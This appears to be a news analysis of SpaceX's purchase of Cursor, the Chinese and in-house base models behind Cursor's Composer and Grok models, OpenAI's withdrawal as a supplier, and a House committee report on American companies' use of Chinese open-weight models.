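Cursor now has an alternative to Chinese base models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August. Cursor wrote in its notice of the purchase (Cursor, 2026) that the deal grew out of an April partnership with SpaceXAI, which was meant to speed up Cursor's model training. It expects access to the world's largest fleet of graphics processors, which would remove the main reason a small company starts from someone else's model.

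Truell described the first result at a Cursor conference in June. The new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, according to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), an account of the talk by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The companies had trained it from scratch on more than 100,000 graphics processors, for general use rather than only for coding, and planned to release it within weeks.

That was very probably Grok 4.5, which followed three weeks later. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) calls it the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, and *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* (Peers) reports that the two companies introduced it together. If it is the same model, none of its parameters come from Kimi. However, a model trained "from scratch" could still have training data that includes text or code written by other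 models.

Cursor's website now lists two families of models, Grok and Composer.

| Model | Released | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 18 May 2026 | Kimi K2.5, which Cursor names |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Very probably none, by Truell's account |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Not given in the purchase notice |

The purchase also led an American supplier, OpenAI, to end its contract to provide models in Cursor. OpenAI announced the decision in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. The Chinese open-weight model was the safer choice with respect to the risk of a supplier withdrawing access, because Cursor already has the parameters and Moonshot couldn't shut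 off Composer 2.5.

### The House report and a possible phase-out

The two committees published their report on 20 November. In its most important sentence about Cursor, they write that Anysphere told them it would consider "phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models", citing geopolitical risk. CNBC had an advance copy and reported this first, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Constantin adds that the plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable, and that neither Cursor nor SpaceX answered CNBC's request for comment.

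The committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees consider models harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor's handling of Composer 2 fits that description closely, as the committees write that the Chinese base "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model".

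The comparison is weaker on how hard the Chinese model would be to remove. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost at once. A Cursor customer can choose another model from a menu, but Cursor itself would have to repeat its training on a different base or persuade Composer's users to move to Grok.

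In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking a law. Two Republican chairmen produced the report, and some of its evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't weigh all of it. In the press release, the House China Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the chairmen also acknowledge a shortage of good alternatives. They examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

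The committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording a model's provenance, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. Cursor could adopt the first two without waiting for Congress. They also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, government contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions.

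Such a ban would have to define what counts as a Chinese-developed model. Cursor could argue that Composer 2.5 is American because most of the compute was its own. The committees would probably disagree, since they write that adapted models carry "the original model's training and behavior". A phase-out raises the same problem. If Cursor used Composer 2.5 to write synthetic tasks or example answers for a new model, that model could pick up some of Kimi's behavior without containing any of its parameters.
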